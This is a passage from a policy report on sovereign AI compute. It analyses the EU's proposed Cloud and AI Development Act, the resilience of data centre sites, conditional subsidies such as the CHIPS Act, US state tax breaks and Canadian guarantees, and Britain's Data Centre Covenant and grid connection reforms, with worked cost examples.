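The rules for audits are stricter. The provider would pay, but the fee could not depend on the result, and the auditor could not, in the previous year, have sold the provider other services related to the audit. Auditors would have access to premises and data. A public register would list every recognised service and keep withdrawn approvals on record for five years. Customers could claim compensation for losses if a provider broke the rules. This is much closer to a checkable outcome than anything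 in the British bill, although an auditor can more easily confirm who owns a company than how it would behave under pressure from a foreign government.

Each member state would decide which level each public activity needs. Within a year of the law's entry into force, and every two years after that, it would assess which activities help preserve public order, in areas such as defence, policing, energy and health. Those activities would need level 2, 3 or 4, and everything else would use level 1. The assessment would have to consider how sensitive the data is, and what would happen if a foreign country gained access to it or the service stopped. A public body using a service that didn't meet the required level would have up to 12 months to move. It could buy an unrecognised service if no suitable recognised one existed, if a similar tender in the past year had failed, or if the cost would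 be disproportionate.

Level 3 has an exception for "associated" countries. Under Article 18, the Commission could let companies from a non-EU country apply if that country met six conditions. Among other things, the country must have no measures that could force a provider to disrupt its service or obey sanctions that EU law does not recognise, and must open its public contracts to European cloud companies.

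### Too strict or too weak

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, attacked the proposal on the day it appeared. Its statement, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), calls levels 3 and 4 "closed-market requirements" that shut out trusted companies because of where they are headquartered. It predicts that 27 governments will each draw the line differently, and that banks and energy companies may have to follow. CCIA wants technical security criteria that any company could meet.

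The law firm Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* reads the proposal more mildly, as grading services by risk rather than simply excluding foreign providers. The proposal also gives the Commission more power to limit fragmentation than CCIA's statement suggests, because the Commission would set the method for the national assessments and could overrule a government that chose the wrong level.

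CCIA is right that level 3 discriminates by origin, as it is meant to. The discrimination is justified if a company's nationality creates a danger that technical criteria would miss, and it does create one for continuity of service. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* points out that a leading American model was suspended nine days after the Commission published its plans. No security audit of Anthropic would have predicted the suspension, because a legal order caused it. Technical measures can do more to protect secrecy. A customer that encrypts its files and keeps the key has some protection against a foreign court, although a model generally has to work on readable data.

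CCIA's complaint about Article 18 also has some merit. It argues that no major technology-producing country meets the conditions, including the EU itself. Most such countries have laws that let them impose sanctions or control exports, and on a strict reading, just having those laws could disqualify them. The United States would almost certainly fail. If Japan and Canada failed too, the exception would have no practical use, and Europe would lose partners that could reduce its dependence on American companies.

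Other critics think the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it. In Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion estimate that about 70% of public activities would stay at level 1 because they do not affect public order. Level 2 would still allow the "sovereign cloud" products of the large American companies. The Commission expects only 10% of uses to need the levels that exclude non-EU providers, according to the University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026). Together, the two estimates would leave about 20% at level 2, and American companies could compete for roughly 90% of public uses.

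Both sets of critics can therefore be right about the part of the market they describe. CCIA's members are shut out of the top levels, but those levels cover about a tenth of uses, if the Commission's estimate holds. That tenth could include some of the most valuable contracts, and the share could grow when governments repeat their assessments.

Warso and Irion also fear that level 1 could become a ceiling. The proposal requires ordinary public bodies to use level 1 services. Because the levels are cumulative, a level 3 service would also satisfy that rule, so a town council could presumably still buy one. It is less clear whether the council could demand level 3 in its tender and reject an American bidder that had only level 1. Warso and Irion warn that the law could even stop public bodies from deliberately choosing a European supplier. A sentence in the final text allowing buyers to require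 a higher level would settle the matter.

The Commission's caution has a practical defence, since European providers are too small to take over most public computing within a year or two. If governments demanded level 3 everywhere, many public bodies would use the exceptions for cost and lack of supply. Eurosmart (2026), which represents Europe's cyber security industry, welcomes the framework as an important step, though its members could expect to gain business from it.

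The most serious gap for AI is hardware. Warso and Irion note that the sovereignty assessment expressly excludes it, and they want critical components included. But AI projects depend so heavily on American GPU designs that few AI services, if any, would reach level 4 if the assessment covered chips. Excluding hardware makes the top level attainable, but a service certified as having "full" supply-chain control would still be exposed to a chip embargo or the withdrawal of a foreign model.

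### Where the aims conflict

Moving compute into the country can make it less resilient if the government puts it all in one place. A single 1 GW site would hold a sixth of the 6 GW that Britain expects to need by 2030, and it would depend on a small number of power lines. Spreading the same machines over several sites would limit the damage from a fire or an attack, but it would raise costs and make the largest training runs harder.

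A second site also helps less than it seems to if both can fail for the same reason. Suppose each of two sites has a 1% chance of a long failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of failures come from a cause that strikes both sites at once, such as a heatwave:

(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.0011

The shared cause raises the chance of losing both sites to about 1 in 900, eleven times as high. The NHS trust that lost two data centres in the July 2022 heatwave had this kind of backup. Sites can also fail together because they share software or staff. According to government figures, ten operators control two-thirds of Britain's live capacity, so two buildings in different cities may still depend on one company's systems.

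Placing sites far apart is the best protection against a shared cause of failure, and for a small country that means using sites abroad. In February 2022, days before the Russian invasion, Ukraine's parliament changed the law to let government data leave the country. Ministries copied their records to foreign clouds, and a Russian missile strike hit a government data centre early in the war. A strict rule keeping data in the country would have left those records in greater danger. However, the move made Ukraine reliant on the goodwill of foreign companies and their governments.

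Estonia keeps more control over the copies of its essential registers that it stores in a data centre in Luxembourg. Under a 2017 agreement, Luxembourg treats the premises much like an embassy, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. This protects the data from a disaster in Estonia and from Luxembourg's courts, but the data centre still depends on Luxembourg for electricity.

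Data embassies are better suited to storing records than to running AI, because a spare copy of a register or a model costs little, while even a small spare AI cluster can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A government could keep its data and a tested open-weight model in two countries and pay a provider in each to make machines available in an emergency, though a host country short of compute might keep those machines for its own use.

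Control can also conflict with security. The large American cloud companies employ far more security specialists than most of their European rivals, so a hospital that moves to a domestic provider may lower its risk from foreign orders but raise its risk of an ordinary break-in. Criminals attack hospitals every year, while orders like the one in June 2026 are rare but can affect every customer at once. Warso and Irion recommend that public bodies use several providers by default, whereas under the proposal they are only asked to consider it. Using two providers reduces dependence on either, but staff must then secure two systems, and the second helps only if they have practised switching to it.

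## Conditions attached to public money

Recovery times and assurance levels protect people only if builders agree to them and meet them. Governments can impose such duties by law, as NIS2 does, or pay firms to take them on. A conditional incentive is public support that a firm receives or keeps only if it meets stated requirements. It can be a grant, a tax exemption, a guarantee or a contract to buy computing time, and each gives the government different leverage over the firm afterwards.

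### When a firm keeps its promise

Suppose a government gives a company support worth S. In return, the company promises to do something that costs it c, such as stocking spare chips or guarding model weights. Let q be the chance that someone discovers a breach, and r the share of the support that the government then recovers (the recovery is called clawback). A company that cares only about money will keep its promise if

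q × r × S > c

A company might receive a £100 million grant in return for a promise that costs £20 million to keep, on terms that let the government recover half the grant if it discovers a breach. With a 50% chance of discovery, a breach would cost the company £25 million on average, so it complies. With a 30% chance, a breach would cost only £15 million on average, so the company does better to break the promise. The two options cost the same at 40%.

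The chances of detecting a breach and of recovering the grant can both be low in practice. An auditor can count spare chips in an afternoon, but weak protection of model weights may go unnoticed until someone steals them. A company may have spent the grant or gone bankrupt by the time the government asks for it back, or the government may decide not to ask because it needs the site.

Paying in stages helps. Suppose the government pays £60 million at the start and holds back £40 million. It doesn't need a court to keep money that it never paid out, so a company caught in a breach loses all of the £40 million and half of the £60 million:

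0.3 × (£40m + 0.5 × £60m) = £21m

The same inspectors, with a 30% chance of finding a breach, are now just good enough to deter one. The deterrent is much stronger if the company must prove it has complied before it gets the last payment. A company in breach then almost certainly loses the £40 million, which is already twice what keeping the promise costs.

Staged payment has drawbacks. The builder must borrow until the money arrives, which is easier for Microsoft than for a new company. The government also loses leverage after the last payment, so a company could collect it in year four and cut its security team in year five. To enforce a ten-year commitment, the government needs to provide support that it can withdraw throughout the ten years.

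The formula leaves out reputation and future business. A cloud company that expects to ask the same ministers for another permit may comply even when cheating would be more profitable by this formula, while a firm that exists to build and sell one site has less reason to comply.

### What the money changes

Even a promise kept in full may be poor value if the company would have built the same site without help. Additionality is the extent to which support causes something that would not otherwise have happened. If 75% of supported projects would have gone ahead anyway, a government has to pay for four to get one that it caused. With grants of £100 million, each extra project costs:

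£100m ÷ (1 − 0.75) = £400m

The estimate of £400 million per extra project may be optimistic. Bartik (2018), in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies of American state and local tax breaks and grants, and concluded that typical incentives probably changed the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the firms that received them. The £400 million figure corresponds to 25%; at 2%, each extra project would cost £5 billion. Bartik adds that many of the studies are biased towards overestimating the effect.

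Conditions complicate this calculation, because a company that would have built anyway might not have built securely. If all four companies meet a condition to spend £20 million each on security, and would not have done so otherwise, the government gets one extra site and all four sites are secure. But if the government only wanted the security, it has paid £400 million for work that cost £80 million.

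It can't simply offer smaller grants up front, because the companies would then have too little to lose. With a 50% chance of discovery and 50% recovery, the grant has to exceed:

£20m ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = £80m

If the government inspects first and pays afterwards, q and r are both close to 1, so it can buy the same security for slightly more than £20 million, about a quarter of the price. Paying afterwards works for companies that can already afford to build, which are also the least likely to need a subsidy for construction itself.

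### Grants and the CHIPS Act

The fullest trial of conditional grants concerns chip factories. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to bring chipmaking back to the United States, and the Commerce Department made its first award in September 2024. The main conditions were these:

| Condition | What triggers it | What the government can take |
|---|---|---|
| No large expansion in countries such as China for ten years | Raising an advanced plant's capacity by more than 5% | The whole award |
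| No sensitive joint research or licensing with certain foreign entities | Signing such a deal | The whole award |
| Starting and finishing on agreed dates | Missing a date without a waiver | Part or all of the award |
| Sharing unexpected profits, for awards above $150 million | Returns far above the company's own forecast | Up to 75% of the award |

The limit on foreign expansion is the easiest condition to enforce, because a new production hall is hard to hide and the Department of Commerce can recover the entire award. The limit heavily burdens some companies, such as Samsung, which has large plants in China. It is also clearly linked to the law's purpose of reducing American dependence on factories that a rival could control.

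The dates have been harder to enforce. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that housed the programme, put a "Target Dates Clawback" into the award terms. Intel, for example, won up to $7.86 billion in November 2024. Its first Ohio factory was due to open in 2025, but by early 2025 the company expected to finish it in 2030 or later. Intel had also lost almost $19 billion in 2024. Demanding repayment would have weakened the company the grant was meant to strengthen, so the threat to recover the money was not very credible.

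In August 2025 the Trump administration turned Intel's grant into shares. The government took about 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, of which $5.7 billion was CHIPS money promised but not yet paid. The rest came from a separate award for defence chips. According to Intel, the stake is passive, with no board seat or special right to information, and the government will vote with the board on most matters. The deal also ended the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion Intel had already received. A 27 August amendment to the funding agreement dropped the project milestones and brought the remaining payments forward, but kept the limits on expansion abroad (Intel, 2025).

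As an investment, buying Intel shares was better for taxpayers than the original grant. The government paid $20.47 a share, about 17% below the market price, and got an asset in return for money it had already agreed to give away. But the purchase was a worse way to get factories built, because cancelling Intel's Ohio project might help the company prosper and so raise the value of the shares.

One new condition has some force. The government received a warrant, a right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its own factory business falls below 51%. That covers about 240 million shares. If Intel sold control while its shares stood at $40, the warrant would be worth:

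240 million × ($40 − $20) = $4.8 billion

Other shareholders would bear that cost, so the board has a reason to keep the factories. The warrant would have no immediate value if Intel's shares traded at $20 or below. The penalty is therefore weakest when Intel is in trouble, which is also when it would be most tempted to sell them.

Equity has spread to other awards. GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), from the office that audits federal spending for Congress, reports that the Commerce Department now considers whether a company will offer equity when it decides how much to award. The department had 49 projects at 24 companies by August 2026 and had amended existing awards for 14 companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) found that public compute programmes made relatively little use of profit-sharing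 and equity, because most of them served basic research with no profits to share.

Staged payment appears to have worked better than clawback. Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion for completed milestones, according to Manufacturing Dive, so it still held most of the $39 billion. As of April 2026, companies had met every required milestone by its due date, though this record is less impressive because some of the amendments changed the milestones.

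MeriTalk's *Watchdog Urges Stronger Fraud Controls for CHIPS Program* reports a GAO finding that the Commerce Department relied mainly on risk assessments made before each award and had no documented procedures for monitoring fraud controls afterwards. False invoices and security measures that exist only on paper are much harder to detect than a missed milestone such as an unfinished building.

The most detailed conditions applied to the grants, which were the smaller part of the support. Commerce expected most grants to cover 5–15% of a project's capital cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* explains that a separate tax credit covers 35% for factories that start construction before 31 December 2026. On a $10 billion factory, the credit is worth $3.5 billion and a typical grant $0.5–1.5 billion. The credit also comes with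 the limit on expansion in China, but not with negotiated milestones or profit-sharing.

### Tax relief in American states

American states support data centres mainly by exempting their equipment from sales tax. The exemption is valuable because servers cost so much. On Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, a 6% sales tax would come to:

$26 billion × 0.06 = $1.56 billion per gigawatt

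An operator that replaces its servers every five years saves a similar amount each time.

Data centre tax exemptions have cost more than legislators expected. Ohio projected a revenue loss of $136 million but lost $1.6 billion, nearly 12 times as much, according to TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions*. Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, also gave up $1.6 billion in its latest fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026). Unlike a grant programme, an exemption has no set budget, so its cost depends on how much companies buy.

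The conditions ask for little in return. Virginia's exemption dates from 2010 and requires companies to meet investment and job targets, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia General Assembly proposes to eliminate sales and use tax exemption* (2026). The standard thresholds have been $150 million of investment and 50 well-paid jobs. At $38 billion per gigawatt, an AI data centre passes the investment test with about 4 MW of computing equipment:

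$150 million ÷ $38 billion per GW = 0.004 GW

A large operator will meet these conditions no matter how rarely anyone checks, because c is tiny compared with S. But the conditions themselves are weak, because neither threshold concerns security or resilience. A company could meet both with a building that has no tested recovery plan.

Virginia's legislative auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by exempted companies would not have come to the state without the tax break. That is far above Bartik's range but plausible for data centres, which serve distant customers, spend heavily on taxable equipment and can choose among many states, while a factory may need to be near its suppliers or workers. Even so, the auditors found in 2024 that the exemption had returned about 48 cents in state revenue for each dollar it cost. They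 also found large gains in jobs and output, mostly from construction.

The 90% figure also measures only what Virginia gained. A data centre that Virginia's tax break draws away from Ohio does not add to the national total. Most states offer a similar exemption, so they probably spend much of the money matching one another's offers. The estimate also dates from a time when power was easier to get. A developer that can find 500 MW in only two or three places may now be willing to pay more for servers. Bloomberg Government's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026) notes that opponents cite signs that much of the building would continue without the exemptions.

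States have begun to withdraw or restrict their tax exemptions for data centres. Bloomberg Government's *States Target Data Center Tax Breaks With Rollbacks, Guardrails* (2026) counted at least 27 bills in 14 states by February, some to end the incentives and others to add conditions on energy, water or construction. Ohio's governor then imposed a moratorium on the state's exemption, and Illinois and Arizona paused theirs. North Carolina repealed its exemption for the electricity that data centres use, according to EY (2026). In Virginia, the Senate wanted to end the exemption while the House of Delegates wanted to extend it with restrictions, and the regular session ended without a budget. If developers keep choosing the states that withdrew relief, the exemptions probably did little to attract them, but it will take a year or two of new projects to tell.

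Washington state made a narrower change. From 1 July 2026, operators can no longer use the exemption when they replace or refurbish old servers (Plautz, *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives*, 2026). Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026) presents this as a way to limit the cost while still rewarding new investment. The change makes sense on grounds of additionality, since a company with a working building and a grid connection will nearly always replace its servers even without the exemption. But ending relief on replacements also removes a benefit that the state could withdraw from an operator that broke a promise years after opening. A state that wanted lasting security conditions might do better to keep that relief and make it depend on a yearly inspection.

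Supporters of the exemptions say they are not subsidies. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* defends them as good tax policy. Supporters usually argue that a sales tax should fall on consumers, and that taxing a company's equipment taxes the same product twice, once when the company buys the server and again when a customer buys the service. Many states exempt factory machinery for this reason. The argument is reasonable, but it supports exempting all business equipment, with no job targets. A state that singles out data centres and asks for something in return should check how much revenue it is giving up for what it gets.

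### Canada's guarantees and offtake

Canada's government has looked for ways to support data centres without paying for the buildings. In December 2024, under Justin Trudeau, it promised C$15 billion in loans and equity for data centres backed by Canadian pension funds, but the programme never launched. *Budget reveals how Ottawa plans to make data-centre deals* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that the 2025 budget, under Mark Carney, let the AI minister, Evan Solomon, negotiate with developers and allowed the Canada Infrastructure Bank to invest in data centres, but gave Solomon no new capital. Solomon said that developers had made many requests for backstops and that the government was not there "to necessarily support a huge industry".

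A year later the government offered backstops after all, which are guarantees to pay if another buyer doesn't. In its 2026 budget, it proposes to use them to deliver the 500 MW pledge, along with offtake agreements (contracts to buy future output, in this case computing time).

Both are meant to overcome builders' preference for customers with strong credit. Builders borrow against signed customer contracts, so a two-year-old startup needs a strong balance sheet to get the compute it would use to build that balance sheet. BetaKit reports that the government seems likely to pool such companies and guarantee their purchase commitments, though the design is still unsettled.

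The government's choice of tool determines who loses money if demand falls. Suppose a pool of startups needs C$100 million of computing time a year at today's price. The market price then halves, and startups that account for 40% of the contracts go bankrupt. If the startups hold the contracts themselves, the provider can resell the bankrupt startups' time for only C$20 million instead of C$40 million, and the surviving startups still pay C$60 million for time that is now worth C$30 million. Under an offtake agreement, the government loses C$50 million because it buys all the time for C$100 million and resells it at the market price of C$50 million.

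| Who bears the yearly loss | No public support | Guarantee | Offtake agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder and its lenders | C$20m | 0 | 0 |
| Surviving startups | C$30m | C$30m | 0 |
| Government | 0 | C$20m | C$50m |

The total is C$50 million in every case, and public support only changes who bears it. Either tool protects builders and lenders until the contracts end. Pooling protects the government if a few startups fail, because the provider can find other customers at about the same price. It protects much less against a general slump, when many startups fail together and the price of computing time also falls. Solomon acknowledged this danger in 2025, saying that "if the music stops for a while" the government would have to be as careful as other investors.

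Offtake agreements and loan guarantees also differ in how well they enforce conditions. Under an offtake agreement, the government buys computing time and can refuse to pay for a service that fails a security test. A guarantee is much harder to withdraw. Lenders will charge more, or refuse to lend, if the guarantee lapses whenever the builder breaks a promise that they can't police. An unconditional guarantee attracts cheap loans but leaves the government with little to withhold if the builder breaks a promise. Offtake is therefore the better tool for enforcing promises on security or access, though it exposes the government to a larger loss.

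Canada has published criteria for large projects but has not yet set the terms on which it would support them. The Government of Canada's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* invited proposals above 100 MW between 15 January and 15 February 2026. The criteria included sovereignty, energy, Indigenous participation, readiness and cost. Successful applicants could sign a memorandum of understanding to explore support. Torys' *Canada promotes investment in sovereign, large‑scale AI data centres* (2026) warned investors that the announcement gave few details of how a memorandum would lead to support. In May the Government of Canada (2026) said that it was advancing work with the telecoms company Telus under the scheme. None of the criteria sets a numerical target, such as a recovery time, so a builder could score well on "sovereignty factors" without promising anything that an inspector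 could check.

An earlier deal shows why the wording matters. In December 2024 the government awarded C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto model developer, to help pay for compute at a new data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, built by the American company CoreWeave. The money supported a Canadian developer and a Canadian location, but it also added to a foreign supplier's revenue. The government has since tightened its terms for smaller buyers and will pay 80% of their computing costs if they use a sovereign provider, according to *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access* (Nichols, 2026).

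Additionality means something different for a guarantee than for a grant. Ali Asaria of the startup Transformer Lab told BetaKit, "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price." If builders can already sell everything they build, a guarantee will not cause many more data centres to be built. It may still change who gets to use them, which is what Canada promised. The government should therefore count the computing time that startups got only because of the guarantee. The guarantee might cause extra building in a slump, but it would also cost the most then.

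### Japan's duty to supply

Japan ties its subsidies to continued supply. Under the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, the government lists products that the country must not run short of, including cloud services, chips and antibiotics. A company that wants support gives the responsible minister a plan for securing supply, which covers how long the company will keep up the service and what it will do if supply runs short. The company must report on its progress every year, and the minister can cancel approval of the plan if the company does not carry it out.

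In April 2024 Japan's economy ministry approved up to ¥72.5 billion for five companies to install AI computing equipment. Sakura Internet, a cloud company, was to receive up to ¥50.1 billion, about half of its planned investment. SoftBank, a far larger telecoms group, won up to ¥42.1 billion the following month. The companies fill their data centres largely with Nvidia GPUs, so Japan remains exposed to a ban on American chip exports.

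Supply obligations address concerns about shortages better than job targets do, but their cost to the provider changes with the market. When demand is steady, the provider would run the machines anyway, so the obligation costs it almost nothing. In a shortage, it must turn away higher bids from abroad to keep capacity for Japanese customers. In a slump, it must keep running machines that lose money. A subsidy for half the purchase price does not cover these later costs, and the machines may be out of date before a long obligation ends.

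The subsidies also probably made more difference to Sakura than to SoftBank. Sakura planned to invest about ¥100 billion when its annual sales were about ¥22 billion, and it could hardly have done so alone. SoftBank's subsidy was less than 1% of its annual revenue of more than ¥6 trillion, so it could have bought the same equipment without help. Sakura is therefore the better recipient if the aim is to fund investment that would not otherwise happen, but repayment would be harder to enforce, because a small company that has put several years' sales into GPUs may have no money left to repay the subsidy. Sakura cut its profit forecast in 2025 after demand for its GPU services fell short of its plans.

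## Faster permits and grid connections in return for commitments

Governments can also offer builders faster planning permission and grid connections in return for commitments on security or resilience. A new data centre has to wait for both, and in Britain the connection alone can take up to eight years, according to wired-gov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (2026). The industry calls the wait for electricity "time to power". A government that can shorten it can often do so without spending much money, and a builder may want a shorter wait more than a grant.

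### What a year's delay costs

A proposal from Britain's energy regulator allows a rough estimate. In Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation on the queue for connections, the regulator suggested that data centres put up a refundable fee of 2.5% to 7.5% of average capital cost, or about £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt. Those figures imply a capital cost of:

£237,500 ÷ 0.025 = £9.5 million per MW

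A 100 MW site would therefore cost about £950 million. That figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate for land, buildings and utility works, so it probably leaves out the servers.

Suppose the builder has finished the site when it learns that the connection will be a year late, and its lenders and shareholders expect a return of 8% a year. The idle building costs them:

£950m × 0.08 = £76m

The loss is much larger if the servers are already inside. At a PUE of 1.3, a 100 MW site has room for 77 MW of computing equipment, which would cost about $2 billion (about £1.5 billion) on Epoch AI's figures. If the machines last five years, a year without power wastes a fifth of their life, worth £300 million, and the money tied up in them costs another £120 million. The total is then about £500 million.

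Few builders would take delivery of £1.5 billion of servers before they had electricity, so £500 million is close to the worst case. A builder that hears about the delay before construction can postpone most of its spending. It still loses a year's profit, and its customer may sign with a site that is ready sooner.

Cash incentives look small beside these sums. The government plans to discount electricity for data centres in AI Growth Zones, and Drax's *Data centres to receive energy bill support from 2027* lists a rate of up to £16 per megawatt-hour for development sites in the Cumbria region. At that rate, a 100 MW site running at full load all year would save:

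100 MW × 8,760 hours × £16 = £14m

The owner of the finished but idle building would need more than five years of the discount to make up for one year's delay.

When the local grid is full, connecting one data centre sooner delays a factory, a housing estate or another data centre. The loss to those projects doesn't appear in a budget. Where the delayed project loses as much as the favoured one gains, the country benefits only if the commitments it obtained in return are valuable.

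### The Covenant's five tests

Britain's Data Centre Covenant is the most explicit offer of this kind. HM Treasury encourages all data centres to meet the covenant's five tests, and strategic ones must meet them to qualify for extra help. The first four rows of the table are based on the Treasury's text and the last on Bot Mutiny's summary.

| Test | What the government expects | Figure to check against |
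|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Sites cover the energy costs they create and support a flexible, clean grid | None |
| Local communities | Strategic sites agree a Local Benefit Plan, with investment linked to their size | None |
| Environment | Efficient use of energy and water, reuse of heat where practical, annual reports from strategic sites | PUE of 1.3 or better for new designs |
| Jobs and industry | Lasting jobs, apprenticeships, and a preference for British suppliers and technology | None |
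| Security | Compute for the NHS and other public services, work with the National Cyber Security Centre, information for government, joint exercises | None |

The one numerical requirement, for PUE, is not very demanding. The large AI sites in Epoch AI's database already average 1.30 at peak load, and PUE measured over a year is usually lower. The requirement also applies to the design, so an operator could meet it with an efficient design and then run the building less efficiently. The annual reports would at least show the difference.

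The first test is hard to reconcile with the discount in AI Growth Zones. The Treasury wants data centres to cover their own costs so that households don't have to, yet Drax explains that sites in the zones would be exempt from part of the electricity system's shared costs. The government says that other customers will not pay more as a result. That is possible in places with more wind power than the network can carry, where a new user would reduce what the grid operator pays wind farms to switch off, but a site near London would offer no such saving. Alexander reports that NESO's chief executive, Fintan Slye, invited large data centres to Scotland in May 2026 because they would reduce these payments.

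The fifth test matters most for resilience. Joint exercises would let ministers practise choosing which services to prioritise in a shortage, and could show how long an operator takes to hand machines to a hospital. South Korea had promised recovery within three hours without testing it, and a realistic exercise would probably have shown that the promise was unrealistic before the Daejeon fire did.

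But the test doesn't specify how much compute an operator must hand over, at what price or by when. Ten standard Nvidia racks draw a little over 1 MW, about 1% of a 100 MW site's capacity. An operator could offer the NHS those racks at the full market price, attend one exercise a year and argue that it had passed. Hospitals might need far more, or only a guarantee of getting machines in an emergency. Until the government works out what they need, neither it nor the operators can tell what a fair commitment would be.

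### The four grid measures

In return, the government promises to help strategic sites with planning and to take four measures on power. The most valuable measure is priority in the queue for grid connections. Between November 2024 and June 2025, the capacity that large electricity users had contracted to connect rose from 41 GW to 125 GW, according to Ofgem. Peak demand in Great Britain was only 45 GW in 2025. About 315 data centre projects account for 73 GW of the queue, and many may never be built, because a place in the queue has been cheap to get and keep.

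In March 2026, ministers proposed the mechanism for jumping this queue in the consultation *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand*. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, once the government labels a project "strategic demand", NESO would have to reserve capacity for it, give it capacity freed by failed projects, and put it ahead of others the next time NESO forms a queue. The streamlined powers for changing the connection rules took effect in December 2025 and expire in December 2028, according to CMS's *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026). Almost a year of that three-year period has passed, and the government has not settled which projects qualify.

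Under the second measure, NESO and the network companies will look for places that may have spare capacity before 2030. This could help a builder that has not yet chosen a site, and it takes nothing from anyone already in the queue.

Under the third measure, the government would help strategic data centres take over other developers' contracts for grid connections before 2030. A company with an early slot but no customer could pass the slot to a company that has one. If companies may charge for their slots, the measure would reward those who joined the queue to sell their places. A price cap, or a rule that NESO takes back unused slots and reassigns them, would avoid that.

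The fourth is a route for "exceptionally strategic" projects, which could generate their own power on site until the grid connection is ready. Bot Mutiny reports that the government would allow this only if the other three measures can't secure capacity in time, and subject to conditions such as energy security. Clark and colleagues give gas turbines as the example. At roughly half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a simple gas turbine supplying 100 MW all year would emit:

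100 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.5 tonnes = 438,000 tonnes

"Temporary" could also mean several years, given how long grid connections take. Developers near Slough, Cardiff and elsewhere are already considering gas turbines, according to a BBC report that Alexander cites. A government spokesperson told her that exceptions to using clean power would come "only in extremely limited circumstances".

The value of all four measures depends on a separate reform proposed by Ofgem. The developer of a data centre above 40 MW would have to guarantee a commitment fee from the day it accepts a connection offer until the site receives power. The developer would get the money back on connection and lose it if it withdrew. For 100 MW, the fee would be between £24 million and £71 million. If all 73 GW of data centres stayed in the queue, and all were above the threshold, their developers would have to guarantee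 between £17 billion and £52 billion in total. Ofgem also wants developers to show at set stages that they have a credible customer, have ordered equipment with long delivery times and can finance the project.

Ofgem planned to decide on these rules later in 2026. If the rules drive out most speculative projects, ordinary builders will wait less and have less reason to accept the Covenant's tests in exchange for priority. The shorter queue would still be good for the country, but ministers would need another way to get builders to improve security.

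### Whether the Covenant has teeth

The campaigner Kat Jones, who called the Covenant toothless, contrasts Britain with countries that have become stricter. In August, Denmark published an emergency law that puts data centres at the back of the queue for the grid. Jones's main concern is climate, but her complaint applies equally to security. The government has set no sum for the Local Benefit Plan and no penalty for breaking promises, and developers still don't know which projects count as strategic.

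That last gap was avoidable. In its *Response to* (2026), submitted on 15 April to the March consultation, the energy company Uniper asked for a clear definition of a strategically important project and said the process for designating projects outside the AI Growth Zones was unclear. The Covenant came out more than six months later with a promise of further details "in due course".

Ministers see the Covenant as an offer rather than a regulation. *Data Centre Covenant* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes the government's promise of "faster and more certain delivery" in return for responsible development. HM Treasury points out that planning law and existing rules on water, noise and pollution still apply to every site, whether or not its owner wants help. On this view the Covenant needs no fines, because a builder that fails the tests doesn't get the faster connection. If a year's delay costs £76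 million, being refused help is a heavier penalty than most regulators impose.

The government's argument works for promises that a builder can keep before the connection goes live. An engineer can check the design's PUE from the plans, and a council can write a Local Benefit Plan into a planning obligation that it can enforce in court, even against a later owner. The argument is much weaker for the fifth test, because a data centre can't supply the NHS with computing time until it has power, and by then the builder already has the faster connection. The compliance condition for grants applies here too, but the share of support the government can recover is close to zero because it can't take back the time the builder saved. Cutting off the power would recover the grid capacity but would also stop the service the government wanted.

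The government could make commitments easier to enforce by signing a contract for the compute before it grants priority, which would set what the operator must pay if it fails to deliver. It could also hold a bond, much as Ofgem proposes to hold a commitment fee, and return it in stages after successful exercises. Permission for on-site generation is easier to use as leverage because it is temporary, so ministers could renew it each year only for operators that had met their commitments.

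Builders can also bypass the Covenant. Clark and colleagues note that councils in England must already give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, and that any data centre can opt to have a Secretary of State decide its application. Sites in AI Growth Zones can also expect quicker connections and lower bills. Unless the government makes those sites pass the five tests, a builder could get much of the Covenant's benefit by building in one of the zones.

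### Acceleration zones in the EU

The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would tie the benefit to a data centre's location. Under Article 10, every member state where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one acceleration zone within six months of the law's entry into force. Governments would consider the grid, network connections, possible uses for waste heat and the reuse of old industrial land. They would also estimate each zone's energy needs and review the analysis at least every three years, so that network companies could build ahead of demand.

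A data centre developer normally applies for each permit and waits while officials assess the site. Under Article 13, the authorities would carry out the common assessments for a zone first and issue a single "aggregated baseline permit" for the area. A developer would need further permits only for matters the baseline didn't cover, such as those specific to its installation. The authorities would have at most 12 months to decide once the developer had submitted a complete application.

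This should save time, but perhaps not where builders lose most of it, because the baseline permit would exclude permits for grid connections, as the European Commission explains in a recital (part of the law's introductory text). A builder could have every planning document within a year and then wait several more years for electricity. Article 13 also sets no consequence for an authority that misses the 12-month limit. Some legal systems treat an application as approved if officials don't decide in time, which makes a deadline more credible but can let a bad project through.

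The builder would give little in return. Article 11 has two conditions:

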